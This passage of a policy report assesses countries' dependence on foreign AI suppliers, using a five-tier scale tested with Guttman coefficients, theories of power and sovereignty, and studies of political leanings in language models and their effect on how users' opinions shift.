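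CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* instead counts projects, tracking 185 government-backed efforts to build AI infrastructure, models or datasets outside the United States and China. India has the most, with 11, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The count measures effort, and a country can make a great effort and remain dependent. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The method paper, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), also excludes routine purchases of commercial AI services. A government that relied on a foreign chatbot in every ministry but had no project of its own would therefore have the same count as one that used no AI.

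*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) comes closer to measuring dependence. It grades 12 countries and blocs on their control over AI and their ability to keep it running through a shock, across energy, minerals, chips, computing, data and models. It rates the United States and China as fully sovereign, and the UAE, Japan and South Korea as partially sovereign. Britain and the EU are only beginning to reduce their dependence, and Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent. The UAE, with more energy and computing projects, ranks above Britain even though American officials attach more conditions to its chips.

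*Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of four pillars, including data, computing infrastructure and control over models. Strength in one pillar can therefore make up for weakness in another. That suits a finance ministry deciding where to spend, but it can mislead about control. A country with excellent national datasets but no chips of its own may get a respectable total, even though its supplier can still refuse it the next shipment.

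### Five tiers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries such as Japan and the members of the EU should accept some dependence but keep it from becoming "subordination". It does not define the point at which dependence becomes subordination. The five tiers below are this report's own attempt to divide the range between the two. The "supplier" can be a company or the state whose law binds it.

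| Tier | Test | Nearest historical term | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier's defaults shape local practice | Do public bodies or a major industry mostly use foreign systems the way the supplier designed them? | Informal empire at its loosest, as in Argentina | The EU's cloud market |
| 2. Future supply is conditional | Does the next chip or model depend on meeting the supplier's conditions? | Hegemony, in Watson's sense | The UAE's chip imports |
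| 3. The supplier can cut off services in use | Could the supplier stop a service that public bodies or a major industry already use? | Protectorate | The June 2026 order |
| 4. The supplier monitors and can veto particular uses | Can the supplier find out about a particular use and forbid it while other uses continue? | Suzerainty | Malaysian data centres with Chinese customers |
| 5. Core state functions run on systems the supplier can direct | Could the supplier change what a ministry, court or army does, rather than just stop its system? | Indirect rule, as through the Resident in Awadh | None documented |

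Tier 1 control requires no threat and often no intention. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that disclose their starting model used Llama, from the American company Meta. Their builders can retrain Llama on local languages, but they start with Meta's design choices. Platt's objection to "informal empire" applies here too, since Llama's wide use may be no more than commercial success. The tier also does not distinguish a country that cannot change the defaults from one that has not bothered to.

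Conditions on future supply (tier 2) resemble hegemony because they often concern a country's dealings with others. Woodward and Rogoyski count limits on cooperation with China among the terms the UAE accepted. Washington may want similar limits on other countries. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, which Reuters reported in August. The draft treats membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not mention China, so the wording could also cover a joint European, Japanese and Korean project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence only that officials considered such a condition.

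A protectorate relied on its protector's forces much as a ministry relies on a cloud service. But the protector had usually promised its help by treaty, and few governments have a comparable promise for AI. Tier 3 depends only on whether the supplier could stop the service. Buying through an intermediary may not protect a customer from a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June, companies that used Anthropic's models through other firms' cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to the developer.

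A supplier at tier 4 keeps the service running and forbids only what it objects to. Britain once held a veto over most of the Transvaal's treaties, and the November chip rule gives Washington a veto over large sales of computing power to Chinese companies. Anthropic's programme for cyber-security customers works similarly, but the company does most of the monitoring and forbidding.

Tier 5 has no documented case. The closest candidate is Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The American company Oracle operates it for the emirate's government and says it will help Abu Dhabi become the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027. Oracle could presumably shut the service down, which is tier 3, but no public evidence shows that it can alter what officials decide. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when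 AI goes to war* warns that middle powers' armed forces rely on foreign models and infrastructure, often without adequate protection against withdrawal. This, too, is a risk of losing the system rather than of a foreigner steering it.

The American appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic accepted that a developer's ability to influence its own models is a security risk, so the idea behind tier 5 is not far-fetched. A supplier that steered a government's decisions would try to hide it, whereas everyone notices a cut-off, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none exists at this tier than at tier 3.

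### Scores for six jurisdictions

In the next table, the supplier is always the United States or an American company. The scores cover public bodies and industries inside each jurisdiction in early December 2026. A yes means the supplier has the power, as shown by a rule in force, an existing dependence or a past event, whether or not it has used that power against the jurisdiction.

| | 1. Defaults | 2. Conditional supply | 3. Cut-off | 4. Monitoring and veto | 5. Direction |
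|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes: its most capable models are American | Yes: its AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Yes: it lost Fable 5 in June and got no exemption | Yes: the November rule covers its data centres | No: no known case |
| EU | Yes: three non-EU providers hold over 70% of its cloud market | Yes: its cyber agency waited months for Mythos | Yes: it lost Fable 5 in June | Yes: a Frankfurt operator needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer | No: no known case |
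| UAE | Yes: Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Yes: most chip shipments need a licence | Yes: Oracle could close that cloud | Yes: licence-free shipments require approval of every end user | No: operating a system is not directing its user |
| Malaysia | Yes: Western companies run most of its largest cloud data centres | Yes: Malaysian-owned operators need licences for new chips | Yes: it lost Fable 5 in June | Yes: operators have to account for Chinese customers | No: no known case |
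| India | Yes: many of its own AI projects run on American chips | Yes: Mythos 5 came back only for approved organisations | Yes: Microsoft suspended Nayara's services | Yes: the November rule covers its data centres | No: no known case |
| China | No: its developers and cloud companies set their own defaults | Yes: even H200-class chips come with conditions | No: its chips and models would keep running | No: no known American monitoring inside the country | No: no known case |

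China's scores are the most debatable. Many Chinese operators still prefer Nvidia, whose software shapes how they write programs, and that could justify a yes for defaults. China's yes for conditional supply is easier to defend. According to Brookings, the United States imposed a licence requirement in 2025 on Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and later reversed the decision. The table covers only each jurisdiction's own territory, so it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere, which Washington can monitor and cut off.

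The other five jurisdictions have identical scores, which shows how blunt yes-or-no questions are. Washington treats Malaysia as a place where chips go missing and Britain as an intelligence partner, yet it has all four of the lower powers over both. A stricter tier 4 would separate them by counting only governments that had agreed to help with the monitoring. Malaysia and the UAE would keep their scores, and Britain, the EU and India would drop to a score of three.

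### Testing the order

The tiers form a ladder only if a supplier that holds a higher one also holds all those below it. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised a test for this kind of pattern in survey answers. A set of questions forms a Guttman scale if anyone who answers yes to a harder question also answers yes to every easier one. In arithmetic, for example, a pupil who can subtract should also be able to add. If you know how many questions on the scale someone answered yes to, you also know which ones.

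Five yes-or-no tiers allow 32 possible rows of answers, and only six of them fit a perfect scale: no tiers, tier 1 alone, tiers 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. An error is a score that breaks the pattern. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of scores that don't:

1 − errors ÷ (jurisdictions × tiers)

For the table above:

1. Six jurisdictions and five tiers give 6 × 5 = 30 scores.
2. Britain, the EU, the UAE, Malaysia and India each have yes on tiers 1 to 4 and no on tier 5. That fits, so they add no errors.
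3. China has a yes on tier 2 without one on tier 1. Changing either score would make its row fit, so it adds one error.
4. The coefficient is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97.

Another method counts each score that differs from the predicted pattern as an error. The pattern predicts that a jurisdiction with a single yes has it on tier 1. China has a no on tier 1 and its yes on tier 2, which makes two errors, so the coefficient becomes 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. Both results are above the usual benchmark of 0.90, which Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, traces to Guttman.

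They are less impressive than they look, because a high coefficient is easy to get when nearly everyone gives the same answers. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching example from California State University, Northridge, shows how to check. For each question, take the share of people who gave the commonest answer, then average the shares. The result is how often you would be right if you ignored the scale and always guessed the commonest answer. In the example, ten people answer five questions, the coefficient is 0.90 and guessing gets 0.60, so the scale adds a lot. For the six jurisdictions, guessing gets:

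(5/6 + 6/6 + 5/6 + 5/6 + 6/6) ÷ 5 = 0.90

The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining gap the scale closes:

(reproducibility − guessing) ÷ (1 − guessing)

By convention it should be at least 0.60. The teaching example reaches 0.75. The tiers pass with 0.67 if China's row counts as one error, but fail with 0.33 if it counts as two.

The usual procedure first sorts the questions by how many people said yes. Here, that would swap conditional supply, which has six yeses, with defaults, which have five, removing China's error and making every row fit. But that would mean choosing the order to suit the data, when the order is what is being tested. Conditional supply may still belong on the bottom rung, because the United States can set terms for China's next purchase of chips even though American companies do not shape how most Chinese people use AI.

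Other reasonable changes to the scoring matter more. The next table counts errors by the fewest changes needed to make each row fit.

| Scoring | Errors | Reproducibility | Guessing | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| China gets a yes for defaults, because of Nvidia's software | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Tier 4 counts only where the government has agreed to help | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
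| Tier 3 counts only where a supplier has cut off an established service | 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, so a sceptic could say that hardly anyone had come to rely on it. Without that case, the only cut-offs of established services in these jurisdictions are those of the prosecutor's email in the Netherlands and Nayara's services in India. (Who disconnected the prosecutor is disputed.) Britain, the UAE and Malaysia would then score no on tier 3 but still yes on tier 4, and the tiers would predict the scores no better than guessing. The original scoring follows the test more closely, because the test is about what a supplier could do, and American companies could close cloud accounts in all three places. But the sceptic's scoring has some merit, and if the tiers clearly formed a ladder, the pattern would hold under that scoring too.

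Six jurisdictions are also too few, because each error moves the coefficient by more than three percentage points. Nor are the scores independent. The June order would be enough to give five jurisdictions a yes on tier 3, and the November rule would be enough to give the same five a yes on tier 4, so ten of the 21 yeses could come from two American decisions. Linacre is sceptical of these coefficients even with better data. In simulations, their values depended heavily on how widely the people and the questions were spread, and he concludes that they are of little use for judging data quality.

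A better test would include jurisdictions where Chinese data-centre operators matter more than American ones, such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. CNAS also found that national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE use Alibaba's Qwen, and that the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its own model. A ministry running its own downloaded copy of Qwen would score yes on tier 1 and no on tier 3, which would add some of the variety missing from the six jurisdictions already tested.

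## Where a ladder built for territories fails

Watson and Doyle built their scales for communities that mostly had their own land, borders and government. A historian can usually establish who controlled Egypt in 1890, even though lawyers disagreed about who should have. It is harder to say who controls a data centre in Malaysia that rents American chips to Chinese customers. The difficulty is only partly new, since older empires did not always fit the scales either.

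### Land, people and companies

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) defines territoriality as authority over a geographic space rather than over people. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. It covered a Canadian in San Francisco but not an American in Toronto, though Anthropic then switched the models off for both. Two weeks later, the test for Mythos 5 changed from nationality to employer.

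Rule over people rather than territory is much older than AI. Strange (1988) points out in *The future of the American empire* that Roman citizenship did not depend on where someone lived, and that rights came in grades from slave to senator. The June order still depended on territory. Washington could bar foreigners everywhere because Anthropic is an American company, and it could not have given the same order to a developer in Hangzhou. The territorial scales therefore still describe fairly well where this authority comes from, but they are a poor guide to where its effects stop.

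A place on a ladder also implies a single superior. Microsoft, an American company, applied European sanctions when it suspended services to Nayara, an Indian customer. Nayara then went to an Indian court. The scoring table avoids this complication only because it treats the supplier as American in every row.

Dependent rulers often had several superiors too. Egypt had both an Ottoman suzerain and British officials, and Krasner gives the example of Andorra, where France and Spain appoint members of the highest court. Historians usually handle this by distinguishing the nominal overlord from the power that makes the decisions. This works for Egypt, where the sultan decided little after 1882, but less well for a data centre in Johor, where Malaysia can cut off the electricity and Washington can stop the next shipment of chips. Lake's separate scores for security and economics are more promising,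 and one could add a score for each supplier.

In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) describes states forming "techno-blocs", coalitions of governments and companies that control parts of the AI supply and exclude outsiders. A state can belong to several, perhaps joining one for computing and another for energy.

The territorial scales mostly put a state at the top, but Weymouth calls the leading chip, cloud and model companies "digital warlords" because they decide who may use their technology largely without state oversight. Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and its programming platform, CUDA, became the standard for AI development without any government adopting it. Weymouth thinks states can contain or co-opt such companies but cannot fully control them. Anthropic's conduct supports both parts of that claim. It refused the Pentagon's terms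 and was punished, but in June it obeyed the Commerce Department, which, according to the Portulans Institute, had given it ninety minutes' notice. The five tiers treat a company and its home state as one supplier, so they cannot show that the two sometimes disagree.

Chartered companies sometimes acted as states long before AI suppliers existed. The East India Company's governors-general, for example, started wars that London approved or disowned a year later. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI suppliers with the American and European oil companies that held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East under concession agreements. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies present themselves as bringing one.

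Both precedents suggest treating the company and the state as separate superiors and asking which can overrule the other. After 1784, ministers could overrule the East India Company's directors on war. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could decide who used Anthropic's models, but the Pentagon could only punish Anthropic for refusing to change its terms.

### Protection, speed and recall

A protectorate gave up its foreign policy in return for protection, and other states could recognise its status. A state that depends on foreign AI gets neither protection nor a recognised status from that dependence. The signatories of Pax Silica undertake only to "endeavor" to provide access, and the UAE's approved list makes licences easier to get without guaranteeing that any chips will arrive.

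Informal empire also had no recognised status and no duty of protection, so AI is not unique in lacking them. Recognition was never a reliable guide to control. *Recognition*, which covers departures from the ideal of sovereign statehood, notes that many universally recognised states lack effective government. Formal promises also gave the rulers of Awadh little protection, but they had treaties to cite, and the last king's family took his case to London. A foreign ministry that lost access to Fable 5 had no comparable document.

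Access to AI can also change much faster than a territory's status. Awadh took ninety years to go from ally to province, while Fable 5's users lost all access in one evening and got it back in under three weeks. The tiers record what a supplier could do, and that probably changed little in June, since the Commerce Department could have sent its letter earlier and could send another tomorrow. If the tiers instead recorded who had access on a given day, Britain would have changed tiers twice in a month.

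On this reading, AI dependence also changes slowly. The Portulans Institute argues that by the time policymakers notice it, it is usually already embedded in code, contracts and procurement systems, which take years to replace. Imperial power could also shift suddenly. Awadh lost half its territory in a single treaty in 1801, and Strange compares empires to trees, some of which fall without warning. American power over AI could also shrink abruptly if a court ruled that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked authority over model access.

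Open-weight models are the hardest case for the old territorial scales because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies, even if its government orders it to. An empire that lets a province govern itself can still send the governor back if it has the troops.

Some of what empires handed over was as hard to take back as a downloaded model. The East India Company armed and trained Indian soldiers, and in 1857 many of them used that training to fight it. A downloaded model also loses value as newer ones appear, and the developer can still withhold those.

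### Power without territory

Strange, a British political economist, tried to separate the idea of empire from territory in the 1980s, when many scholars thought American power was declining because the country's share of world manufacturing had fallen. She objected that they were counting factories inside American borders. She argued that American power depended on the share of world output that American executives directed, including goods that foreigners made under a licence Americans could refuse. Nvidia's processors fit her description well, since Americans design them and a Taiwanese company makes them.

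She called the result a "nonterritorial empire", with corporations in the place of Rome's legions. Washington, she wrote, had far more power over American companies in Japan than Tokyo had over Japanese companies in the United States. Membership came in grades. A Brazilian manager at an American company, for example, could travel freely to the United States and help run businesses vital to Brazil's economy without holding an American passport. When Mythos 5 partially returned in late June, foreigners likewise got access through the American organisations that employed them.

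Strange's name for this kind of influence was structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done", as she put it in *States and Markets* (1988). Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, reproduces her list of its sources:

- Security: the ability to protect people from violence, or to threaten them with it.
- Production: the ability to decide what people make, where and how.
- Credit: the ability to supply or refuse finance.
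- Knowledge: the ability to influence beliefs and to set the terms on which others get access to knowledge.

Strange left trade off the list because she thought these four sources shaped it. For example, two countries might import the same value of computing equipment on very different terms if one of them also relied on the seller for its defence. Her earlier article *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987) concludes that the United States was dominant in all four sources.

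AI models belong to both production and knowledge, which may be why her work has found new readers. *Strangely inspired* calls for scholars to return to her work because control of knowledge, and control through knowledge, have become so important to economic and political authority.

Her approach is better at locating power than at measuring it. She could point to the $140 billion that foreign central banks had spent in a single year to support the dollar, but she had no method for combining power over credit with power over security or knowledge in a single measure. Gwynn reports that her critics mainly objected to her neglect of international regimes, the rules and institutions through which governments cooperate. She also described the American government and the corporations dependent on it as holding power together, so her approach doesn't easily account for a company that defies the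 Pentagon.

### Four kinds of power

*Power in International Politics* (Barnett and Duvall, 2005) leaves more room for power that nobody owns. It defines power as effects, produced through social relations, that shape how far people or states can control their own fate. It classifies power by whether it works through interactions between existing parties or by making the parties what they are, and by whether the connection between the parties is direct or diffuse.

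| | Direct | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Through dealings between existing parties | Compulsory power: one party controls another's actions or circumstances | Institutional power: one party steers others through rules it does not fully control |
| By making the parties what they are | Structural power: linked positions, such as employer and worker, give each side its abilities and interests | Productive power: shared ideas and categories settle what seems normal or possible |

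The June order was compulsory power, even if Washington never meant to harm Britain. Barnett and Duvall consider power from the perspective of those affected by it, and their example is a bombing campaign that kills civilians by accident. The political scientist Robert Dahl's early definition would exclude both cases because it requires one party to intend to change what the other does. Leverage, as the ability to obtain something by offering or withholding, is closer to Dahl's idea. A government planning for cut-offs should probably prefer the wider definition, since an accidental cut-off does as much damage as a deliberate one.

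Institutional power would grow if Pax Silica's members agreed on common export rules, because the US government could then influence what a Dutch company sold without giving it an order. Structural power is harder to see. A country that has always bought its AI may come to see cheaper access as its goal and never seriously consider building a substitute.

Productive power often works through labels. After the Bureau said that Malaysia carried a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", Malaysian ministers had to persuade investors that the country was trustworthy, regardless of what its data centres had done. But investors and journalists repeat the label too, so it is hard to say who holds this kind of power, and a ranking of one state's control over another could not easily include it.

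### Four meanings of sovereignty

Krasner approaches the same problem from the weaker side, by asking what exactly a state has lost. He distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty:

- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the state's borders.
- Domestic sovereignty is an accepted authority inside the state, together with its actual control over what happens there.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from outside authority.
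- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a party that can make agreements.

Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods" that do not necessarily go together. Somalia in the late 1990s could not control its borders, but no outsider was running its government. During the Cold War, other countries recognised the states of eastern Europe, but Moscow had deeply penetrated their domestic institutions.

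The distinction is useful when companies sell "sovereign" AI. Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will define the word for their customers. A cloud that keeps data in the country helps with interdependence sovereignty, but if an American company runs it, American law still applies to that company. The buyer may have paid for only one of Krasner's kinds of sovereignty while believing it had bought them all.

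Krasner also classifies the ways states lose autonomy. They can accept a *convention*, such as a human rights agreement, which binds them whatever the other signatories do, or a *contract*, which binds them only if the others keep their side. A stronger state can use *coercion*, or *impose* its wishes on a state too weak to refuse. The UAE's promises of 2025 resemble a contract, and the Bureau's warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" is coercion. The June order is harder to place, because Washington did not seek foreign governments' agreement or demand anything from them. It comes closest to a type of coercion Krasner lists, a unilateral move that weakens the other side's bargaining position.

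### A profile of the European Union

The EU has the same scores as Malaysia on the five tiers. The Portulans Institute's comparison of seven large economies suggests why this is misleading. It scores them separately on eleven layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI, such as rules and market access. The EU and India are among the strongest in governance and the weakest in production, while Taiwan is strong in production and weak in governance. Averaging the two scores would make these economies look more alike than they are.

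A profile for the EU, using Krasner's and Strange's categories, could look like this:

| Dimension | Where others have power over the EU | Where the EU has power of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Washington can stop hosted models within hours and new chips through licensing | It can download open-weight models that nobody can recall |
| Authority inside the EU | American-run data centres must also obey American law | It can investigate cloud companies and regulate them |
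| Recognition | Members can sign separately, as Germany did with Pax Silica | Other governments accept its signature on agreements |
| Security | Most members rely partly on American forces through NATO | Members have their own armies, and France has nuclear weapons |
| Production | Three non-EU providers hold over 70 per cent of its cloud market | ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits |
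| Credit | Its banks need dollars | EU law binds SWIFT |
| Knowledge | The most capable models are American or Chinese | Foreign companies often follow its rules outside Europe too |

The last entry is based on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, which the Portulans Institute cites. Global companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market.

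Malaysia would have similar entries in the middle column but far fewer in the right-hand one, because it has no equivalent of ASML and foreign companies have less reason to redesign their products for its market. Unlike a single rank below the United States, the profile can also show that the EU has power over third countries while depending on American suppliers. In one dispute, EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off an Indian refiner, which in effect put the EU above India.

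The EU does not fit the territorial model. Krasner uses it as an example of authority that does not match state borders, because its members voluntarily gave some of their autonomy to common institutions.

The drawback of profiles is that ranking them requires deciding which rows matter most. A defence ministry might give most weight to security, and a cloud company to production. Strength in one row also may not offset weakness in another. ASML's exports, for example, would do little to make up for the sudden loss of a model. Tiers are still more convenient for quick questions, such as whether a supplier could close a government's accounts tomorrow.

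### Whether models carry their makers' views

A supplier can also influence a country without threatening it, through the answers its models give. According to Yew and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that South Korea and Japan dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea holds. This answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models.

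Barnett and Duvall do not count it as power when someone freely persuades another person to change their mind, though they think such cases are rare. But they quote Steven Lukes, who suggested that the most insidious power shapes what people want, so that they accept their place without complaint. A chatbot's influence could be of either kind, depending partly on whether models have built-in leanings and partly on whether users absorb them.

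*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for national leanings. The study had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. This avoided direct questions about political opinions, which tend to produce inconsistent answers. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably. This comparison combines the effects of maker and language, although each also made a difference separately.

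Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, reached a rather different result with surveys of moral values. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires, 20 times each under every set of conditions, and compared the answers with those of people in both countries. One questionnaire had 36 items on values such as loyalty and fairness, and 517 Chinese and 515 American participants had answered it. The other, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants, asked whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

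All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese participants. On the second questionnaire, their similarity to Americans was higher by an average of 0.30, on a measure where identical patterns of answers score 1. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, only about a tenth smaller. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also narrowed the gap only slightly.

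The questionnaire on loyalty and fairness is the weaker of the two tests. The average Chinese answers on it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. Even so, every model's answers tilted towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did.

The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values, so the result suggests that even a state with legal authority over developers has trouble controlling everything their models express. It also means that a country that replaced an American model with a Chinese one might get different political answers but much the same moral outlook.

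Training may explain how both results can be true. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, when a developer adjusts how a trained model responds, and says the prompt's language amplifies it. If so, developers may be changing models' answers on geopolitics while leaving their broader moral attitudes closer to the text that models from many countries learn from.

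Other studies find more agreement between models than talk of national AI suggests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3 per cent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political test, though the paper's subtitle calls political bias "instrument-dependent". *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different makers judged political texts very similarly. When the researchers attributed a text to someone from China, all the models agreed with it less, and the drop was largest for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

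A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large stayed in the same quarter of a political test across three languages but changed position within that quarter. Refusals can vary even more. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, an earlier study found that Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English.

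A state can even influence models it neither makes nor supplies. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media affects models through their training data. In two of them, commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when the questions were in Chinese. The tiers don't cover this influence because they begin with a supplier. Beijing could influence what an American company's model tells Chinese speakers in Singapore without leverage over Singapore's access to the model.

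### Whether users change their minds

*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested six models on 4,088 Americans. About 44 per cent of those who discussed American politics with a model said it had changed their views, and the figure for AI policy was almost the same. The study found no significant overall difference between the models on any of the 12 topics. If that holds more widely, the choice of supplier may matter less than the decision to consult a chatbot. But self-reported changes of mind are weak evidence of lasting change, and Americans discussing American politics are a poor test of foreign influence.

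A chatbot's stance may matter more when it is obvious. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave a balanced view. Opinions changed in 59 per cent of the people whose chatbot disagreed, 33 per cent of those whose chatbot agreed and 31 per cent of those who got a balanced view. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

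*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argue for an assigned position on immigration or the minimum wage. Experiments like this, in which researchers instruct a model to persuade, test what a propagandist could do with it. They don't show how the model behaves without such instructions, which is what a ministry buying one for office work needs to know.

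None of these persuasion experiments measured whether a foreign model's own leanings change opinion in a country that depends on it. Buyl's and Haslett's teams studied models' answers but did not test how those answers affect readers. The argument that a model's built-in values can influence people therefore combines two separate findings, that models have leanings and that conversations with them can change minds.

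Warning people that a chatbot is biased gives them some protection against its persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discussed it with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct them. Some first read that the model was biased against their political party. This warning reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent and made people less willing to use AI. Because the model was correcting a mistake, the result suggests that a government that put warnings on foreign chatbots might also make its citizens more resistant to accurate answers.
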